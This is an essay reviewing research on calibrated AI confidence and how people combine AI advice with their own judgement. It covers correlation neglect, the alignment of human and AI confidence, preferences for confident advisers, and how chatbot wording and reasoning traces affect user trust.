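
If an adviser is calibrated, a new user can take its stated confidence at face value. To correct for an uncalibrated adviser, the user needs either a published record or their own experience of which answers proved right, and someone who asks a single question has neither.

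### Advice on top of what the user already knows

So far the user has chosen between two answers, their own and the AI's. People can also combine the AI's evidence with their own, and then the advice may be worth more or less than it would be alone. Amin and colleagues define its value to a particular person as the value of both sources together minus the value of what the person already knew:

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H)

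Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that doctors treat only above some level of certainty. Suppose the disease affects 1% of patients, and the doctor's examination and the AI's reading of the laboratory tests each multiply the odds of disease by 20. Either one alone raises the probability to about 17%, but together they raise it to 80%. If doctors treat only above 50%, neither source is useful without the other, because only the two together can lead them to treat.

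An AI's stated confidence adds nothing when it rests on the same evidence the person has already used. If a doctor and an AI start from even odds and each arrive at 70% from independent tests, the combined probability is 84%. If they both read the same blood test, it is still 70%. People often miss this difference, which economists call *correlation neglect*. A doctor who makes this error and treats only when the probability is above 80% would treat the patient by mistake, even though the AI's 70% was perfectly calibrated.

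In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm from counting shared evidence twice depends on how much of the AI's information the user already has. With little overlap, the advice still helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the user's decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. With high overlap, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone. These results assume that people never learn to allow for the overlap.

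### Why two calibrated judges can still go wrong

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez identify a different problem. They consider yes-or-no questions, where "confidence" means how likely the person or the AI thinks it is that the answer is yes. They assume that a rational user becomes more inclined to answer yes as either confidence rises, and prove that such a user may never reach the best possible decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

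An invented example shows how this can happen. A doctor and an AI judge whether patients have an infection. The doctor's confidence is always 45% or 55%, the AI's is always 40% or 60%, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of patients who really are infected:

| | AI states 40% | AI states 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor thinks 45% | 60% | 30% |
| Doctor thinks 55% | 20% | 90% |

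Both the doctor and the AI are perfectly calibrated. For example, the AI gives a 40% chance of infection to two equal groups of patients, of whom 60% and 20% are infected, which averages 40%. The best rule is to diagnose an infection in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which is correct for 75% of patients. But in the top-left cell, both the doctor and the AI put the chance of infection below 50%. To follow the rule, a doctor would have to diagnose an infection there, then change the diagnosis to no infection when the AI gave a higher chance of one. Without such reversals, the best rule is to diagnose an infection only when both put the chance above 50%, which is correct for 70%.

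Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's *alignment* condition rules out such tables:

P(yes | AI = a, person = h) ≤ P(yes | AI = a′, person = h′), whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Alignment requires that if the AI and the person are both at least as confident of a yes in one group of cases as in another, yes is at least as common in the first group. The *maximum alignment error* is the size of the worst violation. In the example it is 0.40, because when the AI states 40% and the doctor's confidence rises from 45% to 55%, the share of infected patients falls from 60% to 20%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez derive a loss in decision quality that is proportional to this error.

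When the alignment condition holds, the best rule has one cut-off for each level of the user's own confidence, and the user should say yes when the AI's confidence is above it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that alignment also makes the rule easier to learn from outcomes. With 4 levels of human confidence and 12 levels of AI confidence, a user has to learn 4 cut-offs instead of the right decision for 48 combinations. For |H| human levels, |B| AI levels and T decisions, the total loss while learning grows at least as fast as √(|H| · |B| · T) in the worst case without alignment, but no faster than √(|H| · T · log T) with perfect alignment.

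One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the infection example, the AI would state 60% instead of 40% for the patients in the top-left cell. To do this, the AI needs the doctor's confidence as an input before it gives its own figure.

### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 703 participants for an online card game to test whether alignment matters to real people. Of these, 302 only supplied data for recalibrating the AI, and the other 401 played in four groups.

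In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65. They said how likely it was that a card picked at random from the pile would be red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's estimate and could change both answers. A correct final guess won a point, a wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

The researchers made the AI calibrated by construction. Each percentage it stated went with two piles, one with more red cards than that percentage and one with correspondingly fewer. They then varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw, while the AI's estimates stayed the same in three of the groups:

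- *Unbiased:* participants saw a random sample of the pile.
- *Biased away from the AI:* if the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure, the sample tended to have too many, and if it had fewer, too few.
- *Biased towards the AI:* if the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure, the sample tended to have too few, and the reverse. For any given AI figure, people were therefore less confident of red when red was in fact more likely.
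- *Realigned:* participants saw the same kind of sample as in the group biased towards the AI, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's figures.

The best guess in each round was the more common colour in the pile. The main results compare how often each group's final guesses were the best ones, using the group biased towards the AI as the baseline. The alignment and calibration errors come from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's preprint.

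| Group | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error (ECE) | After a poor first guess | After the best first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 | at least 15 points higher | 1–2 points lower |
| Biased away from the AI | 0.10 | 0.090 | at least 15 points higher | 1–2 points lower |
| Biased towards the AI | 0.20 | 0.036 | baseline | baseline |
| Realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 | 2 points higher | 2 points higher |

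Groups with better alignment were much more successful at correcting their poor guesses. Calibration cannot explain this, because among the three groups with the original AI, the group that corrected its poor guesses least had the lowest measured calibration error.

However, those three groups differed in more than alignment. When the cards were biased towards the AI's figure, people's first guesses tended to agree with the AI already, so it had fewer chances to correct them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that useful disagreements were more common in the better-aligned groups. They also calculated the accuracy people could have reached with the best rule without reversals, and it barely differed between groups. The limit in their theorem can therefore explain little of the 15 points.

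The comparison with the realigned group is cleaner because only the AI's figures changed. Multicalibration cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but people improved by only 2 points. The evidence for that improvement was weak after a poor first guess (an evidence ratio of 2.59, meaning that an improvement was 2.59 times as probable as none) and strong after a good one (a ratio above 100). Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer recalibration to have a larger effect but haven't tested it. So far, the experiment is stronger evidence that calibration isn't enough than that realignment solves the problem.

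### Knowing one's own accuracy

Someone deciding whether to follow advice given with 75% confidence also needs to know how likely they are to be right themselves. If they are right 65% of the time but believe it is 80%, they will keep their own answer and lose 10 percentage points of accuracy, even if the AI's 75% is well calibrated.

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They asked 732 participants how likely it was that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, which was true for half of the photographs. For 493 of the participants, four of the eight blocks of photographs included an AI's estimates. The researchers told these participants that the AI was calibrated, and that it was better than the average person but worse than the best. No participant learned the true ages during the task.

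The blocks without AI measured each person's ability and self-calibration. Ability was the share of photographs they classified correctly. Self-calibration was the gap between that share and their average confidence, where a smaller gap was better. Of those working alone, 79.5% were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points from a baseline of 65.5%. Among people of equal ability, those whose self-calibration was one standard deviation better gained a further 1.4 points. Caplin and colleagues' estimates imply the following gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure:

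| | Good self-calibration | Poor self-calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | nearly 10 points | about 7 points |
| High ability | about 5 points | under 3 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI's help. Overconfident people lost out mainly by overruling the AI when it was right, and underconfident people mainly by deferring to it when it was wrong. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, yet 68% of those who had its help did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

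Caplin and colleagues did not assign people to be well or poorly calibrated, so some other trait might explain part of the difference. But the result hardly changed when they added scores from a short intelligence test. Self-calibration also made no clear difference to the accuracy of people who never had the AI's help, though it might have if it were just another measure of ability.

Low-ability participants also tended to be worse at judging their own accuracy, which limited how much the AI helped them. The gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.84 points without AI and 3.86 with it. Caplin and colleagues estimate from their regression that the gap would have shrunk to 2.30 points if everyone had known their own accuracy, but they did not test this.

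The AI's confidence can distort this self-knowledge. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. Some people then judged their own accuracy less well, mostly because they became overconfident. They adopted the AI's correct answers less often and made more mistakes.

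## Why people prefer advisers who sound sure

It is reasonable to prefer confident advice from a well-calibrated adviser, but people also prefer it when the adviser's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, as they did in the puzzle experiment.

Most research on why people prefer confident advisers concerns human advisers. It suggests that people may take confidence as a sign of knowledge, want answers narrow enough to act on, or want an adviser to relieve them of doubt and responsibility. All three explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions about which advice people will rate lower.

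### Sureness as a sign of knowledge

Thomas and McFadyen proposed the *confidence heuristic* in 1995. Under this rule of thumb, speakers sound about as sure as their evidence warrants, and listeners believe people who sound sure. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that these habits lead two people to the best joint choice when they want the same outcome but have evidence of different quality. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) give the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer, so Ben does well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister.

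The heuristic doesn't help when the adviser and the listener have different interests. Few buyers believe a used-car dealer just because he is sure that a car will run for another five years. The heuristic also fails when a speaker's confidence doesn't come from evidence. The researchers scripted the labels in the puzzle experiment, but participants may have responded to them as they would to Ava.

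In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme figures and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected the students' judgments of how much each adviser knew and, in the third experiment, of how often each had been right about whether a stock would rise. People who judge this way would prefer Always-95 to Always-70 and believe that it got more answers right, although both get 70 out of 100.

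Students tended to prefer advisers they thought knew more, as the heuristic predicts. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes an adviser may credit them with more knowledge. Pulford and colleagues add that such studies typically use imaginary scenarios and don't pay participants for good choices.

In their own first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick out a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the suspect, which they could describe to their partner but not show. On the key trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other had a poor one that did not closely resemble any of the photographs. In a pilot study, people working alone with a good likeness picked the right face 73% of the time, and were 71% confident on average when they did. With a poor likeness, they nearly always picked a wrong face, with an average confidence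 of 38%. The students' pay depended on both partners' choices, so they had a reason to agree.

Better evidence made people more confident and more persuasive, which supported the heuristic. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces. In a third, half of the pairs talked face to face and half used instant messaging. Messaging worked equally well, according to The Conversation's *Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, although the researchers had expected it to work less well because it removes tone of voice and eye contact. The heuristic may therefore also apply to AI advice that people read as text.

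These experiments show that people can convey real information to each other through their confidence, but other factors may also have been persuasive. Partners with good evidence typically suggested an answer first, and the other person had little reason to insist on a different one. Price and Stone's experiments isolate the effect of confidence better, but Pulford and colleagues' experiments are closer to a real decision.

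*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) cites a study by Van Swol (2011) in which an adviser's confidence mattered even more on questions with a right answer than on matters of taste. This may be surprising, because people can check a proposed solution to a problem such as a logic puzzle.

Not everyone prefers advisers who sound sure. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain. Advisers whose confidence varied more also seemed more expert. This might help an adviser like 90-or-50, although an adviser can vary its confidence at random and have no discrimination. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, people who enjoy thinking seemed to lean more towards the overconfident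 adviser. The findings may conflict because enjoying thinking and being reflective are different traits.

### Answers narrow enough to act on

If someone asks how long a medicine takes to wear off, "between one minute and one month" is almost certainly right and no use at all. Yaniv and Foster (1995) described a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it, and they modelled this with a penalty, where lower is better:

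penalty = |t − m| / g + α × ln(g)

Here t is the true value, m is the midpoint of the estimate, g is its width, and α is the weight that the person gives to informativeness. Suppose the medicine wears off after 5.5 hours:

- "Four to five hours" is wrong. Its penalty is 1/1 + α × ln(1) = 1.
- "Two to twelve hours" is right. Its penalty is 1.5/10 + α × ln(10) = 0.15 + 2.30α.

Anyone with an α above about 0.37 will prefer the wrong answer.

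Keren and Teigen argued in *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?* (2001) that people consult a forecaster to find out what will happen, and that 90% is closer to a definite answer than 70%. People may therefore prefer the higher figure even if the lower one is better calibrated.

People may prefer advisers who sound sure because they can act on a definite answer, whatever they think of the adviser's knowledge. If so, they would dislike wide ranges and middling probabilities even from a known expert. This preference is partly rational, but it becomes a mistake when people accept a figure that is too high because they like how definite it is.

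Only Keren and Teigen's version can apply to the puzzle experiment. The AI always proposed exactly one of the five answers, so its advice was equally narrow under every label.

### Relief from doubt and responsibility

A sure adviser may also make people more comfortable with a decision. The person who took the cough medicine because the system was "highly confident" has less to worry about beforehand and can blame the system if the decision turns out badly. If people value this, their preference for sure advisers should be stronger when they would be held responsible for a mistake. Sure advice could also be rated more useful without changing any decisions, because people who had already chosen the same answer would welcome the reassurance.

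There is little direct evidence that people prefer sure advisers because they want to ease anxiety or leave decisions to an authority. INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Advisors Afford to Give Uncertain Advice* mentions brain-imaging research that links uncertainty to anxiety, but that doesn't show that people choose sure advisers to feel less anxious. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism seemed to prefer the overconfident adviser more. This might reflect a wish to leave decisions to an authority, but that would hardly explain why people who enjoy thinking also tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

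Woo's experiments tracked how sure people were of their own answers. When the evidence was clear and an adviser agreed with them but sounded uncertain, people often became less confident. This happened most consistently when they had been much more confident than an expert adviser. An adviser's doubts can therefore make users doubt their own answers, but this doesn't establish whether people value sure advisers for sparing them those doubts.

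A 2020 study by Kassirer and colleagues suggests that patients may prefer medical experts who add a clear recommendation to their forecast. This preference could reflect relief from responsibility, but the informativeness account explains it equally well, because a recommendation is also easier to act on.

### An unsure adviser and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether people who like advisers to sound sure also dislike advice that contains uncertainty. It reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In six of them, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, with advice from a different person for each game. The advice was always good because the researchers took it from betting markets. They separately varied how sure the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was. Participants then rated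 how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

The table combines that summary with the results that a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes from the paper:

| Wording | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
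| Adviser begins with "I am not sure, but" | lower |
| Adviser begins with "I am very confident that" | higher |
| "57% chance" or "about a 57% chance" that a team will win | higher than for a flat prediction |
| "I am X% confident that" a team will win | same as for a flat prediction |
| A team is "more likely" to win | no lower than for a flat prediction |
| A range of total points, such as 197 to 217 | no lower than for an exact number |
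| A team will "probably" win | lower than for a flat prediction |

In the last two studies, participants chose between two advisers. When one gave a flat prediction and the other an approximate percentage, more than 80% chose the one who gave the percentage.

Participants rated advisers lower for being unsure, but mostly not for giving uncertain advice. Advisers are unsure when they doubt their own knowledge, while advice is uncertain when the outcome depends on chance. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* illustrates the difference with a juror who is unsure whether a defendant is guilty and a bingo player who cannot know which number will come up next. The defendant is already either guilty or not, and better evidence could reveal which. An adviser can also be sure of uncertain advice, as when a forecaster is completely sure that the chance of rain is 30%.

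People disliked "probably", which doesn't fit this pattern because it describes the game rather than the adviser. Vagueness doesn't seem to be the reason, since they did not mark down "more likely", which is just as vague.

### Advice with a margin of error

People can rate advice highly and still ignore it. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons therefore measured whether people followed uncertain advice, using 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own forecast and then saw a best guess, which came from a statistical model in ten studies and from a human adviser in two. In most studies they chose which number to submit, and accurate forecasts earned a bonus. Some participants saw only the best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval,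 such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60.

Four of the studies show the range of results. The first three rows give the share of cases in which people chose the adviser's number over their own, and the last gives the weight of advice:

| Forecast | Participants | Best guess only | With an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in football games (the largest study) | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% |
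| Hits in baseball games (the only reversal) | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Other people's preferences | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% interval), 40.8% (95% interval) |
| COVID-19 deaths | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Adding an interval to the advice made people more likely to follow it in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was usually small, at about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In one baseball study, an interval raised the share of people who chose the adviser's numbers from 31.1% to 35.4%, even though those numbers were random and worse than people's own forecasts.

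Intervals may persuade because people take them as a sign of competence. In the study of preferences, participants estimated quantities such as how many of 100 survey respondents preferred politics to sports. They rated the adviser's guesses as more accurate with an interval (5.67 or 5.77 on a nine-point scale) than without one (5.37), although the guesses were the same. When Gaertig and Simmons accounted for these ratings, the effect of the interval on people's choices fell from 5.9 to 2.1 percentage points. They had not planned this analysis, and it is correlational, but it suggests that perceived accuracy explains part of the interval's appeal. If so, the confidence heuristic should be broadened to say that people look for signs of knowledge, including sureness.

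People can also check their own guess against an interval. Among participants whose guess lay outside the 75% interval, showing the interval raised the share who took the adviser's number from 37.1% to 44.8%. Among those whose guess lay inside it, the share fell from 25.4% to 23.4%, a difference that could be chance. These results fit the informativeness account, because an interval adds information to a best guess.

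People followed advice with a 75% interval and advice with a wider 95% interval equally often. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people care more about seeing that an adviser has considered uncertainty than about how much uncertainty there is. But both intervals expressed the same amount of uncertainty. For a best guess of 56, the 75% interval ran from 50 to 62 and the 95% interval from 46 to 66, and both correspond to a standard deviation of about 5. A better test would compare intervals of different widths at the same percentage.

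The study's design also shows how little calibration mattered to participants. The researchers made the adviser's guesses exactly right in one fifth of cases, off by 5 in two fifths and off by 11 in the rest. The 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 on each side of the guess, and the 95% intervals extended 7 to 10. Both therefore contained the true answer about 60% of the time, so the 95% intervals were badly overconfident. Participants could not notice this because they never learned the true answers.

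### What "slightly confident" conveys

The label "slightly confident" in the puzzle experiment describes the adviser, so it is closer to "I am not sure" than to "a 57% chance". *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* cites research that people talk about how "confident" or "sure" they are when they lack knowledge, and about how "likely" something is when it is still undecided. Because a logic puzzle has a fixed answer, an AI that is only slightly confident has apparently failed to work it out, and participants may have rated it lower for that. If so, their low ratings are not evidence that they would also dislike a stated 50% probability or a shortlist of two answers.

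It is uncertain how far results from sports carry over to puzzles. An adviser who gives a percentage for a game looks realistic, because nobody can know the score in advance, but one who does so for a puzzle may seem to be admitting that they don't know the answer. Rude (2023) asks whether this difference could explain why some studies find that people prefer precise forecasts while others find that ranges do no harm. However, the survey in the preferences study was already over, so its answers were as fixed as a puzzle's, yet intervals still made the advice more persuasive. Woo found in five experiments that people paid limited attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the type of uncertainty, so replacing "slightly confident" with "slightly likely to be right" might change little.

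When advisers give percentages, people still prefer high ones. In Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 studies, participants viewed figures such as 73% or 85% more favourably than figures close to 50%. The researchers attributed this to the higher figures being more informative. An AI that states 55% might avoid the penalty for sounding unsure but still get lower ratings than one that states 95%.

Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident. Their results support this for an adviser choosing between "57%" and "the Cubs will win", but less so for one who could report a 57% chance as 85%. The students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred the adviser whose figures were too extreme.

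### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations agree that people will like 95% better than 55%, so experiments that only vary the confidence level cannot separate them. Other changes can:

| Change | Confidence heuristic | Informativeness | Relief | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser adds "I am not sure" to the same advice | lower ratings | little change | lower ratings | lower ratings |
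| A sure adviser gives a range instead of an exact number | little change | lower ratings | lower ratings | no lower |
| Users learn how often the adviser is right | sureness matters less | sureness still matters | sureness still matters | sureness matters less |
| Users must answer for their mistakes | little change | little change | sureness matters more | no direct test in these studies |

The confidence heuristic fits the observations best. The third row of the table is based on experiments by Tenney and colleagues and by Sah and colleagues, in which overconfident advisers lost their advantage once people could see how accurate the advisers were. The evidence against informativeness is weaker than it appears in the table, because a range of 197 to 217 points may still be narrow enough to be informative to a basketball fan. Wider ranges could produce the penalty that Yaniv and Foster's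 formula predicts.

Relief is the hardest of the three explanations to judge. Participants in the 2023 studies could lose a small bonus for a bad forecast, but they did not have to justify the forecast to anyone. A direct test would have some people decide for themselves and others decide on behalf of someone who could blame them.

For AI advice, the most useful experiment would repeat the logic puzzles with the same answers but vary how the AI expresses doubt. One group could see "slightly confident", another could see "a 50% chance that this is right", and a third could see two possible answers. If only the first group gave low ratings, the cause would be that the adviser sounded unsure. Asking people separately how much the AI seemed to know, how easy its answer was to act on and how worried they felt would help explain their ratings.

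## How AI answers convey certainty

In the puzzle experiment, every answer came with a phrase stating the system's confidence. Most chatbot answers have no such label. Someone who asks about a cough medicine gets a few paragraphs of fluent text and has to judge how certain the answer is from the wording, the length, any reasoning shown and what they already believe about AI.

### What people expect of a machine

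People seem to assume that a machine is more confident than a person who behaves the same way. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven preregistered experiments with 506 participants. In the first experiment, participants picked which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and guessed how confident each was in every choice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither stated any confidence. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times from one real person's record, so the two were equally accurate and fast on average.

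Five of the experiments compared the confidence that participants attributed to an AI and to a person:

| Task | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Find the striped pattern (robot, human speed) | 54 | 46 |
| Find the striped pattern (robot, machine speed) | 64 | 52 |
| Find the striped pattern ("computer algorithm", machine speed) | 57 | 48 |
| Say which of two countries has more (or fewer) people | 63 | 59 |
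| Say which of six emotions a face shows | 70 | 70 |

Participants also judged confidence from behaviour. In the first experiment they attributed a confidence of 55 to right choices and 45 to wrong ones. Faster choices seemed more confident, and speed mattered slightly more for the robot than for the person. People tend to answer quickly when they are sure, but speed is a poor guide to a chatbot's confidence because its delay also depends on the length of its answer and how busy the servers are.

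The gap between AI and person disappeared for emotions, where the right answer is more a matter of opinion. Participants who watched the person first rated the AI higher (71 against 67), while those who watched the AI first rated the person higher (73 against 69). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make odd choices raised participants' opinion of the AI. But ratings in this experiment also rose over time, which would favour whichever agent came second.

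Colombatto and Fleming tested whether prior beliefs explain why people attribute more confidence to an AI than to a person. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback on every choice. Both algorithms then performed equally well, without feedback, but participants still attributed more confidence to the one that had started out better (59 versus 55). A belief that machines are accurate can therefore make them seem more confident. Such beliefs may not fully explain the gap, because a 25-point difference in earlier accuracy produced only a 4-point difference in attributed confidence, while the gap between AI and person in the pattern tasks was 9 to 12 points.

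In another experiment, participants answered before seeing an adviser's answer. When the adviser disagreed with them, they were more likely to switch if it was an algorithm than if it was a person, with odds about four times as high in the paper's regression. The advice carried no confidence rating, so participants may have switched because they thought the algorithm was more competent. Participants didn't rate the usefulness of the advice in any of the seven experiments, but those who attributed more confidence to an agent tended to rate it as more trustworthy and competent, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.45.

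### What the model's numbers show and its text does not

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. If a question is multiple-choice, researchers can read the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D. This *internal confidence* is often a fair guide to accuracy, but users usually don't see it.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with users' beliefs about the models' answers. Their 301 participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models, all old by now, were GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o-mini on trivia. The researchers call the difference in calibration between internal confidence and users' estimates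 the *calibration gap*, and the difference in discrimination the *discrimination gap*.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Users, default explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
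| GPT-4o-mini | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions they were also overconfident in the models.

The size of that overconfidence depends on the questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the model's internal confidence, so many were hard. GPT-4o-mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger sample they came from. People who believe nearly everything a chatbot writes will be less overconfident if it is right more often, but they will be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

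In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People believed the same answer more when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy.

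### Matching the words to the numbers

The same experiments varied how sure the explanation sounded by instructing each model to write that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, whatever its internal confidence. Each increase in stated certainty made users believe the answer more.

This suggests a simple remedy, which is to base the wording on the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" up to an internal confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. As the last column of the table shows, this reduced GPT-3.5's calibration gap from 0.160 to 0.046 and its discrimination gap from 0.162 to 0.057. For GPT-4o-mini, users' estimates were even better calibrated than the model's internal confidence.

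However, no participant used a system that followed this rule. The researchers simulated it by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to fit the internal confidence. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the default, with an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649.

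The wording changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. Models asked to explain why they were unsure often gave reasons for doubt. For a question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation gave the right answer, that the carts have the same velocity, but ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of the drop in readers' belief may therefore be a response to bad arguments. Calibration and discrimination improved similarly in an additional experiment, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure.

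Matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence did not make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could now recognise many of the doubtful answers but did not know better ones. A user who can check a doubtful answer with someone else, such as a pharmacist, is in a stronger position.

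### Reasoning on display

Many recent models write out a long chain of intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Some products show the full trace, and others show a summary. The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but research has found that it can be unreliable.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how explanations affect people who cannot check an AI's answer. Participants who had finished secondary school each saw the AI's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether an answer was right. The five groups of 25 people saw different material beside the answers. The four groups that saw some explanation also rated whether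 it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. The difference between the two rates was 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided arguments, compared with 6 points for the bare answer. Each acceptance rate also rests on only about 100 judgements,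 so the apparent drop from 54% to 47% for wrong answers could easily be chance.

The one-sided argument, which a model wrote afterwards to defend the answer, had the highest helpfulness ratings and also the highest acceptance of wrong answers. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the full trace helpful, compared with 36% when they found it unhelpful, but only 56% of the answers they accepted in the first case were right, compared with about 64% in the second. A rating of "helpful" was therefore a poor sign that the person had judged well. Participants gave the rating after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they already believed its conclusion.

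High helpfulness ratings and good judgement can go together. Participants found the two-sided arguments helpful 72% of the time, and when they did, they judged the answer correctly 64% of the time, compared with 56% when they found traces helpful.

Reasoning traces may contain signs of doubt, because models often stop to recheck a step. *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to visualise traces, reports that some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others linked their trust to how well they understood the reasoning. The questions were easy, and participants judged about nine in ten correctly with every display, so the study can't show whether the added doubt was about correct or incorrect answers.

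Showing the evidence for each claim can also make people more cautious. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that linked each claim in an answer about research papers to its supporting evidence. They trusted the language model less than with an ordinary interface, but how much they relied on its answers did not clearly change.

### Styles of advice

How an answer presents its facts can also matter. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims as true or false and let them ask for advice. The advice came in eight styles, including direct statements of the key evidence, step-by-step reasoning, Socratic questions, facts with added context, answers missing a crucial detail, answers with absurdities mixed in, and attempts to mislead.

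On average, participants judged 56% of the claims correctly before the advice and 72% after it. Their confidence rose under all eight advice styles, including the Socratic questions, which did not improve accuracy. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic question was how Nike and ASICS were connected. Participants who didn't know could make little use of the question, but they still became more confident in their judgment of the claim.

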